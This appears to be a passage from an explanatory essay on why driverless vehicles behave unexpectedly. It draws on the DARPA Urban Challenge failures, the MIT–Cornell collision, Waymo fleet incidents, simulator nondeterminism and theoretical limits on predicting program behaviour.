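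The accounts also differ on other points. The thesis says Alice ran about 25 programs and 200 threads, while the 2013 article says 48 programs and more than 100 threads, though this may only reflect different ways of counting. The article also places the incident in the "third round" of the Urban Challenge, after two successful rounds, while the 2009 report places it in the third task of the qualifying event. *Sensing, Navigation and Reasoning Technologies for the DARPA Urban Challenge*, the team's final report to DARPA by Burdick, duToit and colleagues, likewise says that Alice completed two of the three qualification tests and failed to qualify because it performed poorly in the merging tests.

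The thesis is the most specific account and goes through the event test by test. According to the thesis, Alice went wrong on both of its attempts at the same test, though a reader of the 2013 article could think that it behaved well twice and then went wrong once. Because the fault returned under the same conditions, it looks much less like bad luck.

### Was it unpredictable?

Someone could reasonably say that the failure was unpredictable. Fifty capable people worked on Alice for 15 months and did not foresee it. If any three programs might interact to produce such a loop, 48 programs make 17,296 possible groups of three, and nobody could check each group by hand at many speeds and on many kinds of road. The calculation above was also easy partly because of hindsight, since it began with the three rules that mattered and left out everything else.

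The van's behaviour still followed from its rules. Anyone who knows the steering limit, the braking rule and how the planner responds to a stop can show, with a page of school geometry, that a van moving slowly into a tight turn can get stuck. No new principle appears when the modules run together. The case is much closer to Turing's story about the voltages, in which he made an assumption in a hurry and later forgot he had made it, than to behaviour that nobody could have derived.

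The figure of 17,296 groups also exaggerates the difficulty. The three rules were in the path planner, the path follower and Gcdrive, adjacent modules that passed commands directly from one to the next. An engineer would have needed to check only what each module required of the one below it. The planner's paths were useful only if Alice could follow them. Writing down that assumption would soon have led an engineer to ask which paths Alice could follow at which speeds, and then, almost at once, to the steering limit.

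So the second reading fits the evidence better, at least for the question of whether Alice could get stuck in this way. The team could have seen that the planner's turns were too sharp for a van that had just pulled away, even though they could not have predicted exactly where it would stop or how often it would brake. Those details depended on the gaps in the traffic and the timing of more than a hundred threads.

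## Why do vehicles that follow their own rules collide with each other?

One team wrote all three programs that trapped Alice and could have recorded what each required of the others. When driverless vehicles from different teams meet on a road, each vehicle is part of the other's surroundings, but nobody can record such requirements because each team knows only its own program.

The best-documented example happened about four and a half hours into the 2007 race. Skynet, a Chevrolet Tahoe from Cornell University, and Talos, a Land Rover from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), collided at low speed while joining a road called Main Circuit. Both had only minor scrapes and finished the race. *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008) reconstructs the accident from the logs of both vehicles. Members of both teams wrote it, so neither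 could easily put all the blame on the other.

During the race a DARPA driver followed each robot in a chase car and could pause the robot by radio. Skynet reached the junction first, drove about two car lengths onto Main Circuit and stopped. It reversed almost to the stop line, moved forward a little and stopped again. Meanwhile Talos passed Skynet's chase car and pulled out to the left of Skynet. Talos then turned right, close in front of Skynet, which had just started to move.

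### Inside Skynet

Skynet's software worked out where the lane was by joining DARPA's map points with straight lines to form a polygon, and the planner normally had to keep the vehicle inside it. This worked well on straight roads and gentle bends, but on a sharp bend the polygon could leave out much of the real lane. At this junction, concrete barriers on the right also took up much of the polygon, leaving the planner little room.

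The planner computed a new path ten times a second. The perception software used random sampling to group laser readings into objects, so the outline of a barrier could change slightly from one cycle to the next. Here a small change was enough to close the gap, and Skynet braked because it had no path. The polygon also forced Skynet to drive close to the barriers, and its sensors tended to produce false detections within 1.5 metres of an obstacle. Skynet stuttered at this corner several times during the race.

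Most of these errors disappeared within a cycle or two. This time the software assigned some readings to the wrong object, and a phantom obstacle appeared in the lane for about two seconds. That was long enough for the planner to treat the lane as blocked and begin blockage recovery, a procedure it used ten times in the six-hour race.

Blockage recovery relaxed the planner's constraints in stages, so that Skynet would not wait forever behind an obstacle that wasn't there. Skynet first reversed to line itself up for the turn again. (The study gives the distance as one vehicle length in one place and about three in another.) It then tried the turn while ignoring small obstacles, but errors in the laser readings made the path appear blocked again. Next, the planner dropped the lane boundaries, but the barriers still appeared to block the way. The team had added a rule against reversing twice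 to prevent an endless loop, so Skynet started a timer and waited instead of backing up again.

Then the outlines of the obstacles shifted slightly, the path opened, and Skynet drove forward. By coincidence, Talos was just pulling out to pass it on the left.

The part of Skynet's planner that chose manoeuvres ignored Talos because Talos was outside the lane polygon. The part that computed the path ignored Talos because it was not yet blocking the way ahead. By then the planner no longer required Skynet's own path to stay within the lane boundary, but it apparently still used the boundary to select which other cars to take into account.

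Skynet's side-facing lasers scanned vertically, so they could roughly locate a car alongside but not measure its speed. The software began tracking Talos as a moving obstacle one second before the collision, when Talos came into view of the front bumper lasers. Fletcher and colleagues call the collision inevitable from that point because Skynet had barriers on one side and Talos on the other, but that may be too strong. Skynet was travelling at about 1.5 metres per second. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, it could have stopped in about 0.7 metres. Stopping might not have prevented contact, since Talos was turning towards it, but the logs show that Skynet did not slow down.

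### Inside Talos

A mistake in Talos's map allowed it to get beside Skynet. The map gave each patch of ground a penalty for driving on it, low inside lanes and high outside them. Where two lanes ran side by side, a strip of high penalty could remain between them, so another step lowered the penalty there. On the approach to the junction, two lanes merged into one. The software correctly stopped drawing the left lane after the merge, but it kept lowering the penalty in the strip beside the right one. This made the lane 3 metres too wide on the map, which showed Talos, stopped behind the chase car, room to drive past.

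At the stop line, Talos checked for traffic from the left, found none and set off. Skynet was stopped in the junction ahead. Talos kept a set distance from obstacles in its lane on ordinary stretches of road, but not inside junctions, because its developers expected obstacles there to be things like signposts, traffic islands and overhanging trees.

Talos's software divided obstacles into static and moving ones, without trying to recognise cars. It closed off an area in front of each moving obstacle so that the planner would not route Talos through it. An obstacle counted as moving only if it travelled faster than 3 metres per second, or about 7 miles per hour. Skynet was travelling at half that speed, so the software classed it as static. Talos therefore planned a path between Skynet on its right and the edge of the lane on its left, then a right turn to line up with Main Circuit.

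As Skynet moved forward, the gap narrowed, and 550 milliseconds before the collision Talos's planner could no longer find a path that ended in a safe stop. Its emergency plan was to brake as hard as possible while keeping the steering from the last good path, which curved right, towards Skynet. DARPA paused the vehicles 150 milliseconds later. Talos had been travelling at about 2 metres per second and was still moving at 1.5 when they collided.

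### Why the threshold was so high

Cars often creep through junctions at less than 3 metres per second, but the team chose that threshold because of problems with an earlier method. An early version of the software treated any object of roughly the right size as a car, and in cluttered streets it detected many cars that did not exist. On one test mission, sensor noise made Talos briefly lose track of a car at an intersection. When the car reappeared, the software gave it a new identification number, so Talos treated it as a new arrival and went out of turn. The team then stopped trying to identify cars and relied on whether an object was moving.

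Movement is also hard to judge from a moving vehicle. As Talos drove past a stationary object, its lasers reached different parts of it, and the visible part could seem to move. The effect is easiest to calculate for a wall seen through a gap. Suppose the gap is at a distance *g* to the side of the vehicle and the wall behind it is at a distance *w*. If the vehicle drives forward at speed *v*, the visible patch slides backwards along the wall at a speed of

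*u* = *v*(*w* − *g*) / *g*

If the vehicle is travelling at 5 metres per second, with the gap 5 metres away and the wall 7 metres away, the patch of wall visible through the gap appears to move at 2 metres per second, which Talos's threshold would filter out. If the wall is 12 metres away, the patch appears to move at 7 metres per second and looks like an oncoming car. The walls at the entrance to one part of the course produced phantoms of this kind, which appear in Talos's logs.

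Talos would have detected Skynet as a moving vehicle only if the speed threshold had been below 1.5 metres per second. With a threshold that low, Talos would also have mistaken the wall 7 metres away for a moving vehicle, and it would have braked or swerved on clear roads, as Stanley did in 2005.

Cornell's team had also had to group noisy readings into objects, but accepted the opposite kind of error. Skynet's software sometimes detected obstacles that did not exist, while Talos's sometimes failed to detect that a real one was moving. At the junction, Skynet stopped for an obstacle that wasn't there, and when it set off again, it moved too slowly for Talos to detect the movement.

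### Which single change would have prevented it?

The study states some of the effects in the table below outright. The others are inferences from its account.

| Change | Likely effect | How certain |
|---|---|---|
| Talos draws the lane at its correct width | It queues behind the chase car | The study says so |
| Skynet waits while a car is alongside | Talos completes its pass | The study says Talos would have passed a stationary Skynet |
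| Talos uses a threshold below 1.5 m/s | It closes off the area in front of Skynet and probably gives way | Inference; it might have reacted too late |
| Talos may cross the lane edge in an emergency | It can brake while steering away from Skynet | The study recommends this but does not claim it would have been enough |
| Skynet's polygon fits the bend | Skynet probably leaves the junction before Talos arrives | Inference |
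| No phantom obstacle appears | Skynet does not reverse at that moment, but may still stutter | Inference, and the least certain |

Driving faster would also have helped Skynet. If Skynet had been moving at more than 3 metres per second, Talos would have tracked it as a moving vehicle and given way. A car creeping through a junction near Talos was therefore less safe than one driving through briskly, which is the opposite of what most people would expect.

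Teaching Talos to recognise cars is a less promising remedy than it sounds. When the researchers later ran a car detector on the images Talos had recorded, it found Skynet and the chase car in only a fraction of the frames and falsely reported cars among the trees. Even a perfect detector would not have shown that Skynet was about to move, since Skynet looked much like the parked cars Talos had driven past in the qualifying event.

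Human drivers cope with this partly by being wary of any car with someone in control of it. Earlier in the race, Skynet was paused in the oncoming lane when a chase car needed to get by. The chase car's driver mounted the kerb instead of crossing in front of Skynet, although there was enough room on the road. DARPA's traffic drivers said afterwards that they couldn't make eye contact with the robots, so they had watched the robots' front wheels to guess what they would do next.

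### The other encounters

Fletcher and colleagues list seven collisions and close calls between robots that day. These incidents involved Skynet, Talos and the German vehicle Caroline, as well as Ben, Odin, Knight Rider and XAV-250, each from a different team.

| Time into the race | Vehicles | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 h | Skynet, XAV-250, Ben | Skynet pulled out to pass a queue and met two oncoming robots in turn | DARPA paused vehicles; no contact |
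| 1 h 30 min | Ben, Knight Rider | Ben moved into a lane where DARPA had just paused Knight Rider | DARPA paused Ben in time |
| 2 h | Caroline, Talos | Caroline turned left across Talos's path | Talos made an emergency stop; DARPA paused both |
| 3 h | Caroline, Talos | Caroline drove slowly towards Talos, which was trying to go round it | Collision |
| 4 h | Odin, Talos | Both stopped at a junction, then both set off | Talos braked and swerved; no contact |
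| 4 h 30 min | Skynet, Talos | Skynet moved forward as Talos cut in front | Collision |
| 5 h 20 min | Ben, Talos | Ben stopped, Talos turned across it, and Ben started moving again | Ben stopped; no contact |

Talos was involved in five of the seven incidents, but it may be overrepresented because the researchers compiled the list from the webcast and vehicle logs, and they had complete logs for Talos. In its collision with Caroline, Talos kept adjusting its path around Caroline, which its software had classified as stationary, while Caroline moved forward. Talos also treated Ben as a static obstacle when Ben crept into the junction near the end of the race.

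Talos collided with Caroline about an hour and a half before it collided with Skynet. Anyone who had studied Talos's log in between could have predicted, without Cornell's program, that Talos might drive into the path of another slowly moving car. To predict that the car would be Skynet, at that corner, they would have needed both cars' programs and the exact laser readings from the concrete barriers.

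People who knew the vehicles well also made wrong predictions. DARPA officials paused Knight Rider in the right-hand lane because its chase car had fallen behind, and they expected Ben to pass in the left-hand lane. But Ben had already started to move into the right-hand lane. Its software had checked that the lane was clear before the officials, trying to sort out the traffic, created an obstacle there.

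### One bug and several trade-offs

Fletcher and colleagues name seven contributing factors in the software of the two vehicles. They regard only one, the mistake that widened Talos's lane, as a plain bug. They describe the others as "more than just bugs" that reflected difficult trade-offs in perception and planning. They conclude that "confounding assumptions across the two vehicles" caused the collision, and that the bug and the road layout contributed.

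Talos's planner assumed that an object moving at less than 3 metres per second would stay where it was. Skynet's planner assumed that a car outside its lane would not cut in front of it. Both assumptions held on most of the course but failed at the junction, where Skynet kept moving and Talos cut in front of it. There would have been no collision if Talos had met a signpost instead, or if Skynet had been alone.

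The teams had also tuned both vehicles to get into their new lane quickly. Heavy traffic and concrete barriers made this necessary in the qualifying event's merging test, which Alice failed. Main Circuit was one-way where the vehicles collided, so there was no oncoming traffic to avoid. Both vehicles still headed for the same position in the lane, and each vehicle's path led into the other.

Some of the other factors look closer to bugs than the paper allows. A lane polygon that leaves out much of a sharp bend is a crude approximation, and the team could have used a smoother curve with little drawback. Talos had already hit one slow vehicle that day, and Skynet had already braked for no good reason at the same corner several times. These incidents weaken the paper's other argument for its conclusion, that the robots handled many similarly complex situations. Only the timing of the two behaviours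 was a coincidence.

The study suggests that vehicles could signal their next moves to each other by radio. Skynet could then have announced that it was about to move off, provided that its software had determined this in time. The announcement would have come late, because Skynet's path opened only as Talos was passing. It adds that many cars on the road would not have the equipment and that some would send inaccurate data.

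### Does it help if every vehicle runs the same program?

MIT's developers could not look up Cornell's rules. If a company's cars all run the same software, its developers can look up the rules its other cars follow, so we might expect those cars to avoid this kind of trouble with each other.

In August 2024, empty cars were honking at one another in a San Francisco car park that Waymo, a driverless taxi company, had rented for vehicles between trips. The Los Angeles Times article *Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking* (2024) quotes Randol White, a neighbour who had heard the honking at all hours for two weeks.

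Waymo explained in CBS News' *Waymo's driverless cars honk at each other, waking neighbors* that it had recently added a feature that made a car honk if another vehicle came too close while reversing towards it. The feature worked well in the city, but Waymo "didn't quite anticipate it would happen so often in our own parking lots".

The same rule behaves so differently in a car park because many more pairs of cars can trigger it. If only one car out of 25 has the feature, it can honk at 24 others, but if all 25 have it, there are 600 combinations of a honking car and a reversing one. Most of those cars will never be near each other, but they also reverse far more often in a car park than on a street. heise online's *Honking in parking lots at night* describes the result as chain reactions. That may be misleading, since nothing in Waymo's statement suggests that one honk set off another,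 and many cars parking at the same time would be enough to explain the honking.

This was probably the most foreseeable of the surprises described so far. Waymo had written the rule, owned every car involved and knew where they parked. It had designed the feature for public roads, and apparently nobody asked what it would do elsewhere. According to Newser, Waymo said that its first repair stopped the honking in the car park but led to a traffic jam in the adjacent street, so the company had to install a second one.

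Two Waymo cars also made contact on 6 December 2025, while turning round in a dead-end street in San Francisco, and a third could not get past. KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds* reports that the two cars were empty and that the company described "minor contact at low speed". Waymo said it was looking into the cause. Without logs like those from Talos and Skynet, we cannot tell whether both cars relied on the same false assumption or one misjudged a distance.

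Cars running the same program can also get stuck because they make the same choice. If two cars arrive at a junction in equivalent positions, a rule to wait for the other car makes both wait, and a rule to go after three seconds makes both go at once. Miami New Times' *Waymo standoff blocks Miami Beach intersection* describes a 2026 video in which two Waymos are stuck in this sort of impasse until one turns right. Waymo did not immediately comment, so the cause is uncertain.

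A standard way out is to make each car wait for a random time. Suppose each picks a delay of between 0 and *T* seconds and takes *s* seconds to notice that the other has moved. The chance that both set off before noticing is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *s*/*T*)²

With *s* at half a second and *T* at 5 seconds, this is 19 per cent. With *T* at 20 seconds it falls to 5 per cent, though the cars behind would have to wait longer. Because the delay is random, it is impossible to predict which car will go first, but the cars are much more likely to get out of the junction without trouble.

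Cars that run the same program also make the same mistakes. Waymo (2024) reported two collisions involving a towed vehicle in December 2023, after which it updated the software across its fleet and filed a recall. BGR's *Driverless Waymo Taxis Are Bugging Out In Atlanta* reports that a dozen or more Waymos got stuck in a cul-de-sac after residents put up a sign to slow traffic. Human drivers would probably have reacted to the sign in different ways, and some would have got out of the cul-de-sac. Mijares Torres (2025) reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* that Waymos also stopped all over the city during a power cut. The advantage of a shared program is that one correction can reach every car.

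Companies whose driverless cars now share the streets know as little about one another's software as the teams did in 2007. World Journal's *誰會讓路？*, a Chinese-language report, describes a video of three driverless taxis, from Waymo, Zoox and Tesla, blocking one another in a narrow street in Austin. The Zoox reversed to make room until it reached a parked car. The Waymo kept edging towards the Zoox, although there seemed to be enough space to pass. One viewer guessed that the Waymo had mistaken the front of the Zoox for its back and was following it. The video ends before the cars get free.

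Encounters like these attract attention partly because they are odd, but they seem to cause little of the serious harm. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and either injured someone or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. When a Waymo made a mistake, it was almost always too cautious, for example by stopping in a motorway lane. A car that stops whenever it is unsure is unlikely to hit another robot at speed, but two such cars can easily get stuck waiting for each other.

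## Is there a limit in principle to what can be predicted?

Someone patient enough could have foreseen several of the failures described so far. They could have found Alice's loop with a page of geometry, and Waymo's honking by thinking about a full car park. But there are four reasons to doubt that even unlimited patience would always be enough. The same program may behave differently from run to run. Tiny errors may grow until they ruin a forecast. There are questions that no algorithm can answer for every program. And some behaviour may be impossible to work out without running the system.

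### When the order of messages matters

Imagine a vehicle waiting to join a main road. Its perception module sends the planning module a message whenever the road ahead becomes clear or stops being clear. The planning module runs ten times a second and reads the latest message. If the message is "road clear", the vehicle sets off and keeps going, because stopping halfway would be dangerous.

Suppose an autonomous vehicle is about to pull out when a car comes into view. Its perception program sends the message "car approaching" 2 milliseconds before its planning program next runs. If the message takes 1 millisecond to arrive, the vehicle waits. If it takes 3 milliseconds because a processor was busy, the planning program reads "road clear" and the vehicle pulls out in front of the car. The programs and the sensor readings are the same in both cases.

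Apollo, an open-source driving program from the Chinese company Baidu, has a similar weakness. Its planning module always computes the same path from the same messages, but the messages reach it after varying delays. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 20 runs of one simulated scene. In 16 runs, Apollo stopped well behind a car that was waiting at a red light. In the other four, it pulled up beside the car, turned left from a straight-only lane, and hit the car.

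The researchers also reran 658 simulated scenes that had ended in a collision, nine times each. Only 471 of the collisions happened every time. They then used recorded messages to reconstruct what the planning module had received at each step, and fed it the same messages again. It produced the faulty path in all 658 cases. The replay reproduced 97 per cent of about 231,000 planned paths exactly, whereas an ordinary rerun reproduced fewer than 1 per cent. So nearly all the variation came from what reached the planning module and when. Because the replay needs a recording of the original run, it can't be used to predict a collision, though it can help explain one afterwards.

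### How much do simulated drives vary?

Simulators can add variation of their own. Many run on game engines, video game software designed to favour smooth graphics over repeatable results. A game engine divides its calculations among several processors, which can finish in a different order each time. The order affects the result because computers round after each addition. In standard computer arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6 if the computer adds the last two numbers first, and to 0.6000000000000001 if it starts with the first two.

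*On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The researchers ran six scenes at a T-junction 1,000 times each. The vehicles followed fixed routes, so no driving program was making decisions. The researchers calculated how much the position of each vehicle and pedestrian at a given moment varied between runs, and considered a standard deviation of up to 1 centimetre acceptable.

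| Scene | Largest spread | Largest spread before any collision, with processors at most 75% busy |
|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two vehicles collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two vehicles and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| A vehicle hits a pedestrian | 59 cm | Practically zero |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | Practically zero | Practically zero |

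Most of the variation disappeared once the researchers left out overloaded runs and everything that happened after a crash. But rare deviations are easy to miss. In an early trial, 997 of 1,000 runs matched almost perfectly and three strayed by more than about 10 centimetres. At that rate, someone who ran the scene 100 times would have a 74 per cent chance of seeing no deviation that large.

A difference of a few centimetres matters only if it changes the outcome. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran 220 scenes ten times each in the CARLA simulator with a driving program called TransFuser++. In 96 scenes (44 per cent), the number of collisions or other violations changed between runs. In one scene, a car in the next lane sometimes got ahead before cutting in, causing a severe crash, and sometimes stayed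 further back, causing a milder one. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only 3 of 1,000 scenes varied, though the driving program and the scenes were also different.

They also report that the similarity between two CARLA runs falls below 10 per cent within 12 seconds. A total this low can result from small differences, because their measure multiplies together the similarities of all the sensor observations and driving commands, and 12 seconds contain 480 of these. An average similarity of 99.5 per cent at each step would be enough. More importantly, in 217 of the 220 scenes the runs already differed within the first three observations. Much of the variation therefore seems to begin while the simulator is setting up the scene, and the simulator's developers may be able to remove it.

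The amount of variation depends heavily on the setup. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) studied two simulators in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) reports that the share of tests that varied on the milder of two measures ranged from 4 to 68 per cent. Valle and his co-authors took failed tests of a small wheeled robot and of a program that assigns lifts to passengers, and repeatedly removed parts, keeping each cut only if the failure still occurred often enough. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, probably because a long test gives small timing differences more chances to change the situation before the fault can appear.

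### Is the vehicle nondeterministic, or only a model of it?

*Modeling Time in Computing* (2008) gives the usual definition of a deterministic system, which is one whose current state and inputs allow only one future state. Apollo's planning is deterministic in this sense if we count the messages it reads as its inputs, but not if we count only the scene on the road.

The computer scientist Edward Lee argues in *Determinism* (2021) that this is true in general. He holds that determinism is a property of models, not of physical systems, and that it depends on how people define a model's inputs and behaviour. In slides from 2016, he credits the underlying principle to the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023) supports this principle by building both a deterministic and a probabilistic model of two planets. *What Distributed Computing Got Wrong* (2026)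 summarises Lee's draft book on the subject as attributing nondeterminism in computing to modelling choices and denying that it inevitably results from running programs side by side.

None of this makes the vehicle at the junction easier to predict, because if the order of arrival is an input, a forecaster has to predict that order. Lee's argument is more useful to designers, who can choose a model in which the order is fixed and then build a vehicle that conforms to the model.

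One way to do this is to put a time stamp on every message and have each module process messages in the order of their stamps. A module then has to wait until no message with an earlier stamp can still arrive. If messages take at most 20 milliseconds and the modules' clocks differ by at most 1 millisecond, it waits 21 milliseconds. The planning module would then always read "car approaching" before taking a decision with a later stamp. The drawback is the delay, during which a vehicle travelling at 40 miles per hour covers about 38 centimetres. The method also guarantees the order only while no message takes longer than 20 milliseconds.

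Lohstroh, Menard and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Lingua Franca for Deterministic Concurrent Systems*, survey several families of designs that control nondeterminism and note that the existing ones tend to require centralised control. *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems* cites two projects as evidence that deterministic designs are practical: PRET, which gives software the precise timing of digital circuits, and Ptides, which is for programs that run on several computers. But no such design can control the order of events on the road. For example, whether a car comes into view just before or just after a laser scan still depends on the car's driver.

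### Small errors that grow

Even a deterministic system can be hard to predict if small differences in its starting state grow, because nobody can measure that state exactly. The weather is a familiar example. *Introduction to Engineering Mathematics and Analysis* (2023) recounts that the mathematician Henri Poincaré found equations with this property in the late 1800s. The book calls such behaviour non-deterministic, which is confusing because such equations can allow exactly one future for each starting state.

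While an error is small, it grows roughly as

*δ*(*t*) = *δ*₀ exp(*λt*)

where *δ*₀ is the error at the start and *λ* is the rate at which neighbouring paths separate. Suppose the error doubles every second, so that *λ* is about 0.69 per second. An error of 1 millimetre then becomes about 1 metre after 10 seconds. If engineers measured the starting position a thousand times more precisely, to a thousandth of a millimetre, the error would reach 1 metre after 20 seconds. All that extra precision would extend the forecast by only 10 seconds.

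A vehicle on an open road is not usually so sensitive. If it drives with its wheels fixed straight ahead and its heading is wrong by half a degree, it drifts sideways by about 1 metre in every 115. That error grows steadily and does not keep doubling. In practice the vehicle also steers. Its controller measures the distance from the planned path and turns the wheels to reduce it. In the simplest case, the error shrinks at a rate proportional to its size:

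*e*(*t*) = *e*₀ exp(−*kt*)

With *k* at 0.5 per second, a vehicle that starts 1 metre off its path is 8 centimetres off after 5 seconds and less than 1 centimetre off after 10. Suppose gusts of wind also push it sideways at up to 10 centimetres per second. The error may then never disappear, but it settles to no more than 0.1 / 0.5 metres, or 20 centimetres. After that, the vehicle will stay within that distance of its path, although nobody can predict its exact position at a given moment because the gusts are unpredictable.

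Mitra and colleagues found something similar in their model of Alice. The van's deviation shrinks over a long stretch of path if the brakes do not come on too often, the turns are not too sharp for their length, and the controller updates often enough for the van's speed.

Feedback can also make errors grow. If a controller makes one correction at each step, and each correction is half the size of the error, an error of 1 metre shrinks to 50 centimetres and then to 25. If each correction is instead two and a half times the error, a vehicle 1 metre to the right of its path ends up 1.5 metres to the left, then 2.25 metres to the right. Alice's swinging from side to side during its development looked similar, but its cause was more complicated.

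Steering also cannot undo the effect of a small difference that has changed a decision. At the junction, the controller keeps the vehicle on its planned path whether that path enters the main road or ends at the stop line. In one of the MetaDrive scenes that Osikowicz and colleagues examined, the vehicle stayed in the middle lane in some runs and moved right and hit the pavement in others. A millimetre or a millisecond can therefore matter when the vehicle is close to a choice like this, while between such choices the controller removes much larger errors.

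### Questions that no algorithm can answer

In 1936 Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the program will eventually stop. Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result in 1953. His theorem applies to any property that some programs have and others lack, provided the property concerns what a program computes, as opposed to how its text is written. No algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program has such a property.

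Suppose a checker could determine, for any vehicle control program, whether it ever commands full throttle. Take any program *Q* and write a control program that runs *Q* with its outputs disconnected and then commands full throttle. The new program commands full throttle if and only if *Q* stops, so the checker could also determine whether *Q* stops. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every *Q*, so the checker cannot exist.

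The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but people can still answer the question for particular ones. If every throttle command must pass through a final line of code that reduces anything above 30 per cent to 30, the program never commands full throttle. A reader can verify this without understanding the rest of the code. Engineers can also write programs so that such questions are easy to answer.

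Rice's theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A vehicle's computers have a fixed amount, so in theory a checker could go through every state they can be in, but there are far too many. Alice ran 48 programs, by one count. If each could be in only ten states, there would be 10⁴⁸ combinations. A computer that checked a billion combinations a second would need about 3 × 10³¹ years. Ten states is a very low estimate, since a single 32-bit number can take more than four billion values.

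But few questions depend on every combination. The three programs in Alice's loop would have had 1,000 combinations. If all 48 programs had formed a chain and engineers had checked each one only against the next, they would have had 4,700 combinations to check, 100 for each of the 47 pairs. Whether these local checks together prove a claim about the whole vehicle depends on the assumptions that connect the modules.

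### When a program controls a moving body

A vehicle's position and speed vary continuously, so it has infinitely many possible states, even though its computers have finitely many. Engineers often represent it as a hybrid system, a mathematical model that combines a program's discrete steps with the continuous motion of a physical body. In a model of the van Alice, a command to brake and the arrival of a new path are discrete steps. Between them, differential equations describe how the van's position, heading and speed change. Engineers check whether the model can ever reach an unsafe state, such as one in which the van is 2 metres off its path.

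No algorithm can determine which states will be reached for every hybrid system, because a continuous variable can store an unlimited amount of information. A model can represent the number *n* as a distance of 1/2ⁿ metres, halving the distance to add one and doubling it to subtract one. With a few such counters and suitable rules, it can simulate any computer program. An algorithm that could always determine which states a hybrid system reaches could therefore also determine whether any given program stops, which no algorithm can do.

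This argument requires perfect precision. The number 100 would correspond to a distance of about 10⁻³⁰ metres, far smaller than a proton. No real vehicle could store a number this way, and a single bump in the road would erase it.

There are also restricted kinds of hybrid system for which an algorithm can always compute the reachable states exactly. Mitra and colleagues mention models whose only continuous variables are clocks, and models whose variables change at constant, bounded rates and are reset whenever those rates change. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues consider such restrictions artificial. Under a strict reset rule, a van's speed would have to jump to a new value whenever the van started to brake. But they add that engineered systems have more structure than hybrid systems in general. They used a class of hybrid system that resembles Alice more closely, in which the controller acts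 at roughly regular intervals.

Another way round the problem is to ask a narrower question, such as whether the vehicle will stay at least a certain distance from every obstacle for the next 5 seconds. Mitra and colleagues describe how a finite number of simulations can settle such a question for many deterministic models.

Suppose a vehicle with a known speed and heading starts somewhere within a square metre of road, and differences between runs at most double every second. If two runs start within 1 centimetre of each other, both along the road and across it, they will be within 32 centimetres of each other in both directions after 5 seconds. Engineers can therefore divide the square metre into 2-centimetre squares and simulate 2,500 runs, one from the centre of each. If all of these runs stay more than 32 centimetres away from every obstacle, then no run that starts in the square metre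 will hit one during those 5 seconds, including the infinitely many that nobody simulated.

For a period of 10 seconds, the method needs 2.56 million runs with the same margin, because differences can grow by a factor of 1,024. If the steering keeps differences from growing, four runs are enough for either period. Checking a vehicle that corrects its errors well therefore takes far fewer runs. The number of runs also rises steeply with the number of unknowns. If speed and heading were uncertain too, and each needed 50 values, the 5-second check would take 6.25 million runs.

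The method cannot settle cases where the vehicle can come arbitrarily close to an obstacle without touching it, because any margin would be too large. It also needs a reliable limit on how fast differences grow, and it must allow for the simulator's rounding errors and for what happens between its time steps. In 2013 Mitra and colleagues described extending the method to nondeterministic models as an open problem, and a vehicle whose messages arrive in varying order would need such a model.

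### Behaviour that people can only find by running the system

The philosopher Mark Bedau defined "weak emergence" in 1997. A large-scale feature of a system is weakly emergent if someone could derive it from the parts, their rules and the outside conditions, but only by simulating the system. The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram had proposed a related idea in the 1980s. He called a process computationally irreducible if no calculation can find its outcome with substantially less work than going through its steps.

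Wolfram's best-known candidate for irreducibility is Rule 30, which governs a row of black and white cells that all update together. Each cell's next colour depends on two conditions: whether its left neighbour is black, and whether the cell itself or its right neighbour is black. The cell becomes black if exactly one of these is true, and white otherwise. When the row starts with a single black cell, the colours that this cell takes over time look random. In 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether there is a shortcut for calculating them, so irreducibility was then unproven even for Rule 30.

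We can, however, establish some facts about Rule 30 without simulating it. Since a white cell with two white neighbours stays white, black can spread by at most one cell per step in each direction. A cell 1,000 places from the starting black cell must therefore stay white for the first 999 steps.

Engineers use invariants to reason about vehicles in the same way. An invariant is a condition that, once true of a system, stays true whatever the system does next. For example, engineers can prove that a vehicle never gets more than 1 metre from its path by showing that whenever it is exactly 1 metre away, it is moving back towards the path. Mitra and colleagues point out that this check does not necessarily require solving the equations of motion. It would work even if the vehicle's movements within the boundary were too complicated to calculate in advance.

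Most of the surprises described so far would not count as emergent under Bedau's definition, because people could have derived them without a simulation. The moment when Skynet's path reopened beside Talos is a better candidate, because it depended on small changes in the laser readings from one planning cycle to the next. Even there, it would be hard to show that a simulation is necessary, since nobody has had much reason to look for a shortcut.

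Even an irreducible process can be predicted if a computer can run through its steps faster than the process does. A simulator that runs ten times as fast as the vehicle could simulate an hour of driving in six minutes. It would still need data on the gravel, gusts and other drivers the vehicle would meet in that hour, but a forecaster would lack that information even if the driving program were very simple.

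### Which kinds of prediction do these limits affect?

| | Exact path | A property that always holds | Frequency | Explanation after the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nondeterminism | Impossible unless the design fixes the order of events | Possible if the property holds for every order | Possible with repeated runs | Needs a record of the messages |
| Growing errors | Possible only for a short time | Often possible if feedback limits the errors | Often possible | Needs precise records |
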